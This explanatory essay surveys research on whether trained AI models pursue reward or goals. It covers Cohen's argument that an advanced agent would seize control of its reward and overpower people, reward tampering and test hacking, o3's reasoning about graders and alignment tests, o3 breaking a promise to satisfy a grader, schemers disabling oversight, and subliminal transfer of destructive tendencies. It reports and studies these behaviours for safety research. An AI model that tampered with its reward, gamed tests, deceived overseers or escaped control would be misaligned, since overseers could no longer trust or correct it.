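- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing those hypotheses.
- It has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the explanation that the designers had in mind.
- Testing is cheap.
- Its actions give it some way of gaining control over the source of its reward.

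The agent would also have to defeat the people who tried to stop it, and Cohen thinks it probably would if it were smarter than they are. It would then keep using energy to protect its reward, because there is always some risk left to reduce. Cohen's example is defences against comets, which might raise the chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. People could not use that energy to grow food. Cohen has asked whether laws could ensure that nobody deploys such agents, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

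The assumption about bias can easily fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than "I am on planet Earth, and a computer rewards me when it records a win", so a rational program wouldn't test the second explanation. Cohen thinks this protection weakens as agents take on work that requires them to understand computers, cameras and people.

Cohen replies to Turner that an agent that has to work out in each new situation what counts as success must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, such as the score on the screen in a new video game. Whatever the observation is, it has a physical source that the agent could interfere with. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could get far more reward than any person could without trying to. Cohen's answer to the evolution example is that evolution is a slow and fairly dumb optimizer, and that better algorithms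 will much more quickly discard policies that miss out on reward. Cohen likewise thinks CoinRun agents are just not very advanced. A better agent that found the coin in a new place would try one hypothesis, see whether it brought reward, and adjust. Cohen concedes that an agent can't do this if it no longer sees its reward.

That concession matters for language models because a deployed model usually has fixed parameters, receives no training score, and learns what to do mainly from a request in words. But a coding agent does see test results as it works, and may treat a pass as evidence that it is doing the right thing. On Cohen's reasoning, we would then expect the agent to interfere with the tests rather than the training record. Such a model belongs in the proxies row of the table above. Part of the disagreement is therefore about words, as Cohen recognises. Where others would say that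 a program "just wants to win at chess", Cohen says it believes that reward comes from winning.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether training produces an agent that makes long-term plans to maximize reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start with such an agent and work out what it would do. Turner doubts that ordinary RL produces one, but their analysis could still be correct if he is right.

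### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without giving it a model of its surroundings to plan with. Other systems do plan for reward. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches ahead and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, with a bonus for moves it has explored less. Its reward function rewards winning, so AlphaZero pursues reward in one clear sense. But the developers built in the rules of the game, and its search covers only what happens on the board, so it has no prospect of tampering with the machine that records its reward.

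Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that the claim is false even with Turner's restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does its own planning. Branwen's example has two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network with no input learns by REINFORCE to pull the left lever. If the payoff moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A second network gets the same kind of training, but it has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and the payoff switches now and then. With its parameters frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a switch and then abruptly changes to the other. It has learned a procedure for finding out where the reward is. The training algorithm can produce this procedure without any concept of levers or switches, just as evolution produced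 people who can plan without being able to plan itself.

This example refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce a system that tracks reward, but it doesn't show that such systems are common. The network received its rewards as input, and the payoff moved often enough for tracking to be useful. The example also has no task apart from getting the reward, so it can't show whether the network would choose reward over a completed task, which is the criterion in Turner's definition.

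### Turner's later revision

Many readers took reports that language models often cheat on their tasks as evidence against Turner. In December 2025 Turner replied that these readers were confusing two kinds of behaviour, both of which Amodei and colleagues had called "reward hacking" in 2016. One is reward optimization, in which the AI tries to raise its numerical reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. The other is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. Turner says that almost all the reward hacking observed in language models is specification gaming.

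Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay and agrees that models trained on reward don't seek it by definition, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example of reward-seeking. Turner classes the same behaviour as specification gaming. The hacking alone doesn't show who is right, because a model pursuing reward and a model pursuing passing tests would both do it.

As evidence for the prediction, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong drive to tamper, but weaker evidence about what more training would do. Suppose that tampering always earned the reward, that honest attempts earned it half the time and never improved, and that developers repeatedly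 retrained the model on its successful attempts. The odds of tampering would double each round, and after twelve rounds about half of all attempts would be tampering. Tampering is also only one form of reward optimization. Another is simply choosing whatever the model expects to score best, and Turner acknowledges that there are no good data on models that do this.

Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimization more likely. The main reason is that language models learn what reward is before RL starts, so thoughts about reward can occur early and training can reinforce them. Turner has withdrawn the earlier argument that such thoughts would come too late to matter. Pretraining text also contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and a model that classes itself as a clever AI might behave like the stereotype. Finally, giving language models particular priorities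 has proved easier than Turner expected, and reward could presumably be one of them.

Turner nevertheless predicts that RL will not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer, and specifies what would refute this. A published result would have to show an RL-trained system choosing a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, when it can't have both. The behaviour would have to come from standard RL, not from instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by deceiving the process that assigns it, and not merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

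To refute a second prediction, about the cause, researchers would need to meet the conditions above and also show that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype. They could replicate the result in a model pretrained without any text about AI, show that it persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AIs are removed, or trace it convincingly to RL alone.

### What selection favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines the rival positions in one framework. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motivation do equally well by this standard.

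Some patterns seek reward, or something close to it, such as keeping their own influence after deployment. Schemers have a different long-term goal, and seek reward because a high-scoring model gets deployed and may then gain power. The remaining possibility is a kludge, a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model in conversation, that together produce high-scoring behaviour. If the reward has flaws, a model that wants only what its developers intended scores lower than any of these, because it passes up reward that the others collect.

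We therefore can't tell from high scores which motivation a model has. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that models that behave the same way in training can behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable oversight once it has the chance, while a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry out a strategy it has never needed.

Choosing among the candidates requires looking beyond reward to what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors. Pretraining is an important one. During RL, many current models probably never try certain hacks that would have earned reward, so their behaviour stays closer to the base model's. The variety of training tasks also matters. With only a few reward functions, a model can score well with a narrow motive for each. When new kinds of task keep arriving, a general motive such as "find out what scores well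 here" works from the start, and training strengthens it each time.

Developers also select among models by testing them before release. For example, they can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A straightforward reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motive, but a model that wants to keep its influence would refuse. The framework is more useful for deciding what evidence to look for than for predicting what a model will pursue. Mallen adds that it leaves out a model's own reflection on its aims, which could matter more than anything the framework includes.

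### Models that reason about their graders

Much of the recent evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of o3 saved during a part of its RL that trained only capabilities, before any safety training. They measured how often the model engaged in "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it might be scored or monitored when the scenario doesn't mention this. Metagaming became more common as RL went on, in tests of both ability and good conduct. In the conduct tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this RL included no such tests. On at least one task, metagaming increased even though the model's reasoning didn't get longer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring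 Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar change in a simpler setting, where the model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

In one transcript the model considers what to tell a review board "to maximize final reward". Turner lists several explanations other than that the model pursues reward for its own sake. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its pretraining text, or treating reward as a means to something else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise say that one can't infer the reason for the model's misconduct directly from its written reasoning. They also found that successful reward hacking in training stayed very rare over the same period.

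On a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell during later training from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the large drop in metagaming means that the model had better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasons down.

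Other evidence also suggests that models reason in ways they don't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. It doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval or uses its guess about the grader to work out what the task requires.

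### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to separate the grader's preferences from everyone else's. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only the preferences, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. If each copy then writes code in the style its own documents attribute to the grader, the researchers conclude that beliefs about the grader influence the choice.

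The preferences were not simply stated in the prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test, or disbelieve it. Giving the model a belief only about what the grader likes would not have been enough, because a model trying to please users might infer that they like the same things. Models made inferences of this kind in preliminary experiments.

The team applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities-focused RL. On harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, they set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during RL, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later versions were merely better at absorbing the documents, those other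 preferences should have shifted too.

In a second, higher-stakes experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents changed its behavior mainly when they said that the grader rewarded honesty.

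Training that rewards cheating strengthens the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to produce two models that passed coding tasks by editing the test files. On a choice between two ways of writing a list, believing that the grader preferred one of them shifted the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average, and its cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5 the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than one trick. (Whether cheating spreads to conduct that has nothing to do with graders is a separate question.)

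The 33-point shift in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that a model can lean towards graders without being trained to cheat. A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* thinks the concept of a grader may come from pretraining text about schools, where tasks and grades go together. That would fit Turner's revised view, in which a model gets the idea of reward from imitation and RL reinforces it.

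The study's evidence of growth comes from a single RL run, most of the tasks were short, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to how they trained that model, not to the method. The result casts some doubt on the absolute size of the preferences, but much less on the change between early and late versions.

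The results also don't refute Turner's prediction. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval in itself or as a means to something else. In the style experiments, the model could complete the task whichever party it sided with. The promise experiment did set the task against the reward when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, and the late version then usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. But keeping a promise is also honest, and Turner's test requires the model to influence the signal itself, which keeping a promise doesn't do. Honesty can't explain one transcript from the study, in which the user asks for an odd number, data attached to the request show that the grader rewards even ones, and a late version of o3 deliberately ignores the user. But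 the model is still satisfying the grader, not tampering with the signal, and the researchers say they picked the transcript by hand. On their evaluations aimed at this kind of behaviour, the two o3 versions they tested acted on the grader's preferences in 39% to 42% of runs.

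## Whether an imitator of goal-directed agents becomes goal-directed

The versions of o3 that sided with their grader had already received a lot of reward training. A model trained only by imitation might also come to pursue goals, because most of the people and programs it imitates pursue goals. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected results, and changes its actions when different ones are needed to get those results. For example, a programmer who wants working software tries another repair when the first one fails, while a programmer who restarts the server after every failed test, whatever the cause, is only following a habit.

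### From prediction to pursuit

The argument that imitation produces goal-directed systems has three premises:

1. The demonstrators act for the sake of goals.
2. To predict what they will do in new situations, a model has to work out what their goals recommend there.
3. A system that works out what a goal recommends, and then does it, is acting for that goal.

If all three hold, a good enough imitator of goal-directed agents is also goal-directed, and the fact that a model "was only trained to imitate" is not reassuring.

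Most people act for goals, but a data set combines the writing of many people. An agent with an ordinary goal would have no reason to produce the programmers' mixture of 70% proper fixes, 25% requests for help and 5% hardcoding. Until the text gives some clue about who wrote it, a perfect imitator of the group isn't pursuing any one member's goal.

The clue can come from the imitator's own output. Suppose 90% of the programmers are scrupulous and hardcode 1% of the time, while the other 10% are careless and hardcode 41% of the time, which again makes 5% overall. On the first failing test, the imitator hardcodes 5% of the time. If it does, the hardcoded line becomes part of the text and is evidence about the author, raising the chance that the author is careless from 10% to 82%. The imitator then hardcodes 34% of the time on the next failing test in the same session, compared with 3.5% if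 it had not hardcoded on the first.

For the rest of that session, the imitator behaves like somebody with fairly steady aims. But it got those aims from a random draw, and a new session starts again at 5%. Goals that last only as long as the prompt are poorly suited to a plan that takes weeks, unless the system keeps notes. Those notes can lead it to imitate the careless programmer again in the next session.

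The premise about new situations is weakest where people act from habit, since a model can predict a habit by learning it, and strongest where the goal stays the same but the situations change too much for any list of habits to cover them. Even then, the goal and the recorded situation may not determine what the demonstrator does. For example, the programmers who asked for help might have just seen a colleague change the file, and the record might leave this out. The imitator would then learn to ask for help a quarter of the time, whether or not anyone had changed the file, and after asking it would act as though someone had changed it.

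*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this an auto-suggestive delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence of an observation that never happened. The paper also describes a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden factor is the model's implicit guess about what sort of agent is acting. For example, if most players who sacrifice a queen go on to botch the attack, a model asked to continue a game that White wins will tend to avoid the sacrifice, even if it could have played the rest correctly. A system that was pursuing the win and knew its own strength would not avoid the sacrifice for this reason.

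The last premise, that doing what would serve a goal amounts to acting for it, is the most contentious. A novelist who works out how a poisoner would avoid suspicion isn't trying to poison anyone. Unlike a real poisoner, the novelist only writes the actions down. This difference disappears when software runs a model's output as commands, because a command to delete a file deletes it however we describe what produced it. But the novelist will also let the poisoner fail if the story requires it, and a perfect imitator likewise reproduces failure. If the programmers it imitates write fixes that pass 60% of the time, its fixes must pass 60% of the time, even if it can write better ones.

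So the imitator applies its abilities to copying the demonstrator accurately, and serves the demonstrator's goal only as far as the demonstrator did. A commenter on a forum post by Branwen (posting as gwern) similarly thinks that a model trained by maximum likelihood on existing data is less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcing its own samples, but "still somewhat goal directed", because it has to simulate goal-directed agents while also covering everything else that might come next.

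Michael Cohen, who expects advanced reward-trained agents to seize control of their reward, is much less worried about imitators. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument" and the "Rational Subroutine Argument". Worries of this kind usually start from the idea that a planner is simpler than a huge catalogue of human habits, so training might produce a planner whose goals are only roughly human. Training discourages this because such a planner predicts badly wherever its goals and the demonstrators' goals lead to different actions. But training can't penalize a goal that leads to the same actions throughout the training data and different ones later, like running right in CoinRun. Such a goal is hard to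 rule out by measuring how well the model predicts.

### Chess without search

Chess suits the argument because the goal never changes and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish makes these estimates by searching through possible continuations, but the researchers trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the 15.3 billion estimates without any search. A short program plays by running the network on each legal move and picking the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

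The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

This is good evidence that imitation can produce play that serves a goal in unfamiliar positions, but weaker evidence that an imitator works out the goal for itself. Stockfish's estimates already measure each move's effect on winning, and the pursuit of winning comes from the program that picks the move with the highest estimate. The version that learned only to copy Stockfish's chosen move is a fairer test. In a comparison using smaller networks, the one that copied moves solved 65.7% of puzzles and the one that learned the estimates solved 83.3%. Ruoss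 and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the amount of data, since each position yields one best move but an estimate for every legal move.

The network also sometimes failed to finish off games that it was winning easily. In one game it chose a forced checkmate in five moves over one in three. Its input is only the current board, with no record of earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. These failures don't establish that the network lacked the goal of winning, because the labels were partly responsible. The researchers had scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so nothing in the training data favoured the quicker one.

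Later work examined networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose strongest searchless network learned to match how often a search visited each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that such networks represent good moves several turns ahead. This gives some support to the premise that prediction requires working out consequences. Sandmann and colleagues found in 2025 that on puzzles with a single winning move, a smaller network often computes that move in its middle layers, but the final layer then overrides it in favour of a safer one.

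Miłosz and colleagues think that imitating a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. A search visits moves to examine them, so the number of visits is only a rough guide to which move a player without search should make. Such a player also gets into different positions from the ones it trained on. To correct for both problems, they trained the network further on the results of games against itself. About two thousand steps of this training raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% and its success at finding checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

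These gains are small, and they came from moves the imitator had nearly chosen. In 71% of the original network's failures, the right move was its second choice. The additional training recovered no solution that the original had given a probability below about 5%. A version rewarded only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in actual play. Miłosz and colleagues don't call these networks "grandmaster", as others do, because nobody has tested them in games with long time limits.

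### Copying an agent that is still learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, imitated agents that were still improving, unlike a chess engine, whose skill stays the same from game to game. They ran an RL algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved each agent's observations, actions and rewards throughout training. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the long stretch of history before it. The loss was the ordinary imitation loss, with no term for reward.

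In one of the tasks, the agent searches a dark grid of 81 squares for the one that gives a reward. In a harder task, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. When the researchers tested the trained transformer on new tasks with its parameters frozen, its reward rose from one attempt to the next until it was close to the best possible. The only thing that changed was its input, a record of its own attempts.

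The most informative comparison is with a second transformer trained the same way, but only on the records of agents that had finished learning. In most of the tasks it failed to explore and didn't improve. When the researchers gave both models the record of a mediocre agent to start from, the one trained on experts stayed roughly at that agent's level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. A learner's next attempt is slightly better than its last, so a model that predicts it accurately also improves. An imitator can therefore surpass the behaviour it starts from, though the original RL algorithm eventually reached a slightly higher level.

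This is the clearest case of an imitator that acquires the pursuit of reward from its demonstrators. It is less clear how far that pursuit extends, because the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, although in one experiment the model coped when the researchers moved the rewards from mostly odd-numbered levers to mostly even-numbered ones. The goal also stayed the same within each run, so these histories would not have taught the model to follow a changing payoff, as Branwen's two-lever network learned to do when its payoff switched during training. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a 2026 survey of such methods, accordingly advises developers who filter learning histories to keep the moments that reveal when old information has stopped being valid. The experiments also can't show whether the model would choose the reward or the task, because, as with Branwen's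 levers, there was no task apart from the reward.

### Goals inside a predictor of actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for representations of the demonstrators' goals inside the imitator. The demonstrators had to visit coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls and irrelevant colours, either by moving around a grid or by controlling the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers trained networks to predict the next action, and to some extent the next observation, from records that contained no rewards and no labels showing which colour the demonstrator was heading for.

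In the grid version, a simple linear classifier could nevertheless read the current destination from the network's internal activity, and it did so more reliably as the demonstrator's movements made the destination clearer. This showed only that the information was present. To test whether the network used it, the researchers trained a small linear adjustment for each destination, which changed the activity in the middle of the network but left the network itself unchanged. Switching on the adjustment for a given colour made the network go to the destination of that colour. By switching on the adjustments in sequence, the researchers got the network to complete longer tasks, with the destinations in orders that had never occurred in training.

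The network had evidently learned how to reach a destination from many starting points, not just how to continue familiar routes. In a simple world, this strongly supports the premise that predicting goal-directed agents requires working out which actions serve their goals. But the researchers chose which destination to switch on and when. Without their intervention, the network infers a destination from the record and continues toward it. It can pursue any of the goals it has seen, but has no standing preference for one of them.

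Reward training can supply the preference. Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network that discovered useful adjustments without being told the destinations, then used RL to reward good choices among those adjustments rather than individual movements. The method solved tasks on which ordinary RL fine-tuning failed. If something similar happens in language models, a small amount of reward training could have a large effect, because it would only have to select among goals that the model can already pursue.

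### What passes from teacher to student

The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* reports that distilling the reasoning of a large reward-trained model into a small one takes less compute than applying RL to the small model, and is notably more effective. In the failing-test example, if the teacher hardcodes answers 80% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly will too, even though the student has never received a reward. Whether removing every hardcoded answer from the teacher's output would prevent this depends on what else the student can learn from that output.

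Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained to imitate another can pick up a preference that the training data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it mainly where teacher and student started as the same model.

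*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This changes what the teacher says about cats and also, in ways specific to that model, which digits it picks. A student that starts as the same model can match the digits by learning nearly the same vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. When the researchers undid the change along that vector in the student, more than half of the effect disappeared. A different model represents cats differently, so training it on the digits does little to make it like cats.

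Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the input) used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

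Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs, but there it was usually slight. Among students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of the teacher's animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points when their designs differed.

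Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a model can pass on a tendency to delete things, which is closer to a goal than a favourite animal is. They trained a teacher to prefer deletion, had it carry out harmless tasks such as listing files, and threw away every record that mentioned deleting anything. On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation that executed their actions, 33.9% of the students' runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4%.

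Individual results varied widely, with three students trained in the same way ranging from 8.8% to 59.8%. The filter may also have contributed. It kept between 64 and 245 of the teacher's 400 records but nearly all of the control teachers' records, so the remaining records could together show a pattern that no single record does.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied how far an agent will pursue its objective at a stated risk of harming people. They trained two copies of a model as teachers, one to accept such risks and the other to avoid them. Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Students built on other models learned from these answers and then faced choices between their objective and someone's safety. One student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0%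 after learning from the risk-accepting one. For a second student the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving these out of training reduced the gap by 29% for the first student and 59% for the second, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens made little difference. The effect was weaker with teachers from another model family, and the students' willingness to refuse harmful requests didn't follow their teachers' in any consistent way.

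The students also acquired the trait without seeing any of the teacher's writing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them by the probability it assigns to each token. The aim is imitation, since the student ends up closer to the teacher, but the student learns from scores on its own output, as in reward training. Students scored by the risk-accepting teacher avoided harm 28.4% and 33.4% of the time, compared with 35.8% and 42.5% for those scored by the cautious teacher.

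In all these experiments, the researchers installed the trait on purpose, with an instruction or with fine-tuning. None started with a teacher that had come to care about its grader through ordinary RL. It would not be surprising if that concern for the grader also passed to students, given that a trade-off between objectives and safety can pass through correct answers to science questions, but this is still an extrapolation.

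### Whose goals they are

When a language model writes the next line of a story about an ambitious character, the network has to represent the ambition somewhere, but we wouldn't normally call the network ambitious. Marks and colleagues consider the same issue for AI assistants. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, that a system prefers some futures to others, thinks through what its actions would lead to, and acts to get the futures it prefers. They ask whether the agency a chatbot shows comes from the Assistant character or from something else in the network, and they set out a range of answers.

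On the operating-system view, the network is like a simulator and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Only the characters have goals, and the network itself has none. Post-training may change the character or add something like a content filter, but it doesn't create a new agent. If this is right, developers who understand the Assistant's goals understand the goals of the whole system.

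The shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster, holds that the goals belong to the network itself. The network plays the Assistant for its own reasons, which may be nothing like human reasons, and it could stop playing the Assistant in unusual circumstances. If this view is right, the Assistant's good behaviour would be much weaker evidence about what the system will do.

The router view falls between these. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even though no character has that aim. Marks and colleagues give another example, a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020,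 in which case the system misleads the user although none of its characters has lied.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of the agency to belong to the characters a network simulates. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out what the network learned in pretraining, though they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. The second is that a network that can already simulate people with many different goals can easily satisfy its post-training by adapting one of those characters. Neither reason applies to a network that learns chess or Go purely from reward, because it has no characters to adapt. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, although they had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

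Another test was meant to remove the Assistant by leaving out the usual chat formatting. Claude Opus 4.6 received only the words "Please write me a poem about cats". Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably show some sign of them here, so this result is evidence against the more extreme versions of the shoggoth view.

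### The coin flip

Another of their experiments points the other way. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that breaks off just before the result of a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the model is to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its most preferred tasks. If it lands tails, the model is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

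The researchers repeated this in 50 variants, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five others and assigning heads and tails both ways round. The trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Since the assignments were balanced, a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the pattern.

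A pure forecaster should give each side of a fair coin a probability of about 50%, as the base model did. The result is therefore good evidence that the trained model is no longer just forecasting text, even when it is producing the user's words, but it doesn't show where the preference lies. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the network's other voices. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the network has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. They don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

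The model's avoidance of "tails" may not require a preference about outcomes. When the researchers gave the same model the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any dialogue, it always changed the subject. A model with a trained reflex against dangerous text might avoid "tails" simply because a dangerous program is likely to follow. Replacing the poisoning task with one that is merely tedious would test this. Another test would be to make the model accept something it disfavours now to reach the preferred task later, since a reflex would not lead it to make that trade.

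The comparison with the base model also doesn't show which kind of training was responsible, because post-training includes both imitation of chosen answers and reward for the model's own answers. Researchers could find out by running the same 50 variants on a version of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning and before any RL.

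## Whether a model trained to predict people will act as people do

The base model in the coin-flip experiment gave heads and tails roughly equal chances, as a good forecaster should. But developers mostly want models to act, for example by answering customers and editing files, so it matters whether a model will do what the people in its training text would have done. Researchers disagree about whether it will, partly because they disagree about what kind of thing such a model is.

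### Predictor, imitator, simulator

A predictor gives a probability to each thing that might come next. An imitator does what its demonstrator would have done. A simulator runs a situation forward step by step, including the behavior of anyone in it.

The same network can predict, imitate or simulate programmers, depending on the software around it. Given a failing test, it may predict that the programmers would write a proper fix 70% of the time, ask for help 25% of the time and hardcode the expected output 5% of the time. If a program picks an action at random with those probabilities and carries it out, the system imitates the programmers. If the program also adds each result to the text and runs the network again, the system can simulate a programmer working through an afternoon.

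The word "simulator" comes from an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* explains Janus's argument that the language models of the time were simulators, which continue a text. This set them apart from the AIs earlier theorists had imagined, which were agents with built-in goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. One user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The model was continuing a text both times, and a text about a super-smart AI is more likely to contain a good answer. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no goals.

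Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used to assume that RL from human feedback turned ChatGPT from a simulator into something more like a genie. After reading Janus and others, he came to think that it still only simulates, but now always simulates the same helpful assistant, which is close to what Marks and colleagues later argued. On this view, the danger comes from the characters the model simulates, and it might simulate a dangerous one without anyone asking for it. For example, if someone asks for the best way to get paperclips and the model takes "best" literally, it has to work out what an agent obsessed with paperclips would do.

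*why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* finds no deep difference between simulators and predictive models. That seems right for a perfect model, since text drawn from perfectly accurate probabilities is indistinguishable from what people write. The choice between the two terms does matter for real models, which are imperfect.

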